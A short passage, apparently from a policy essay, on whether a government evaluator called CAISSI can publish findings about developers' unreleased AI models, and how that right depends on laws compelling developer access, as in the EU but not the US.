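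Developers would probably resist, and some might stop giving CAISSI access to their unreleased models if a bad result could become public, even in outline. The government could offer the 30 days of early review only to companies that accept the rule, but a company that didn't want the review could refuse both. An evaluator's right to announce findings is therefore secure only if the law requires developers to provide access, as it does in the European Union but not in the United States.
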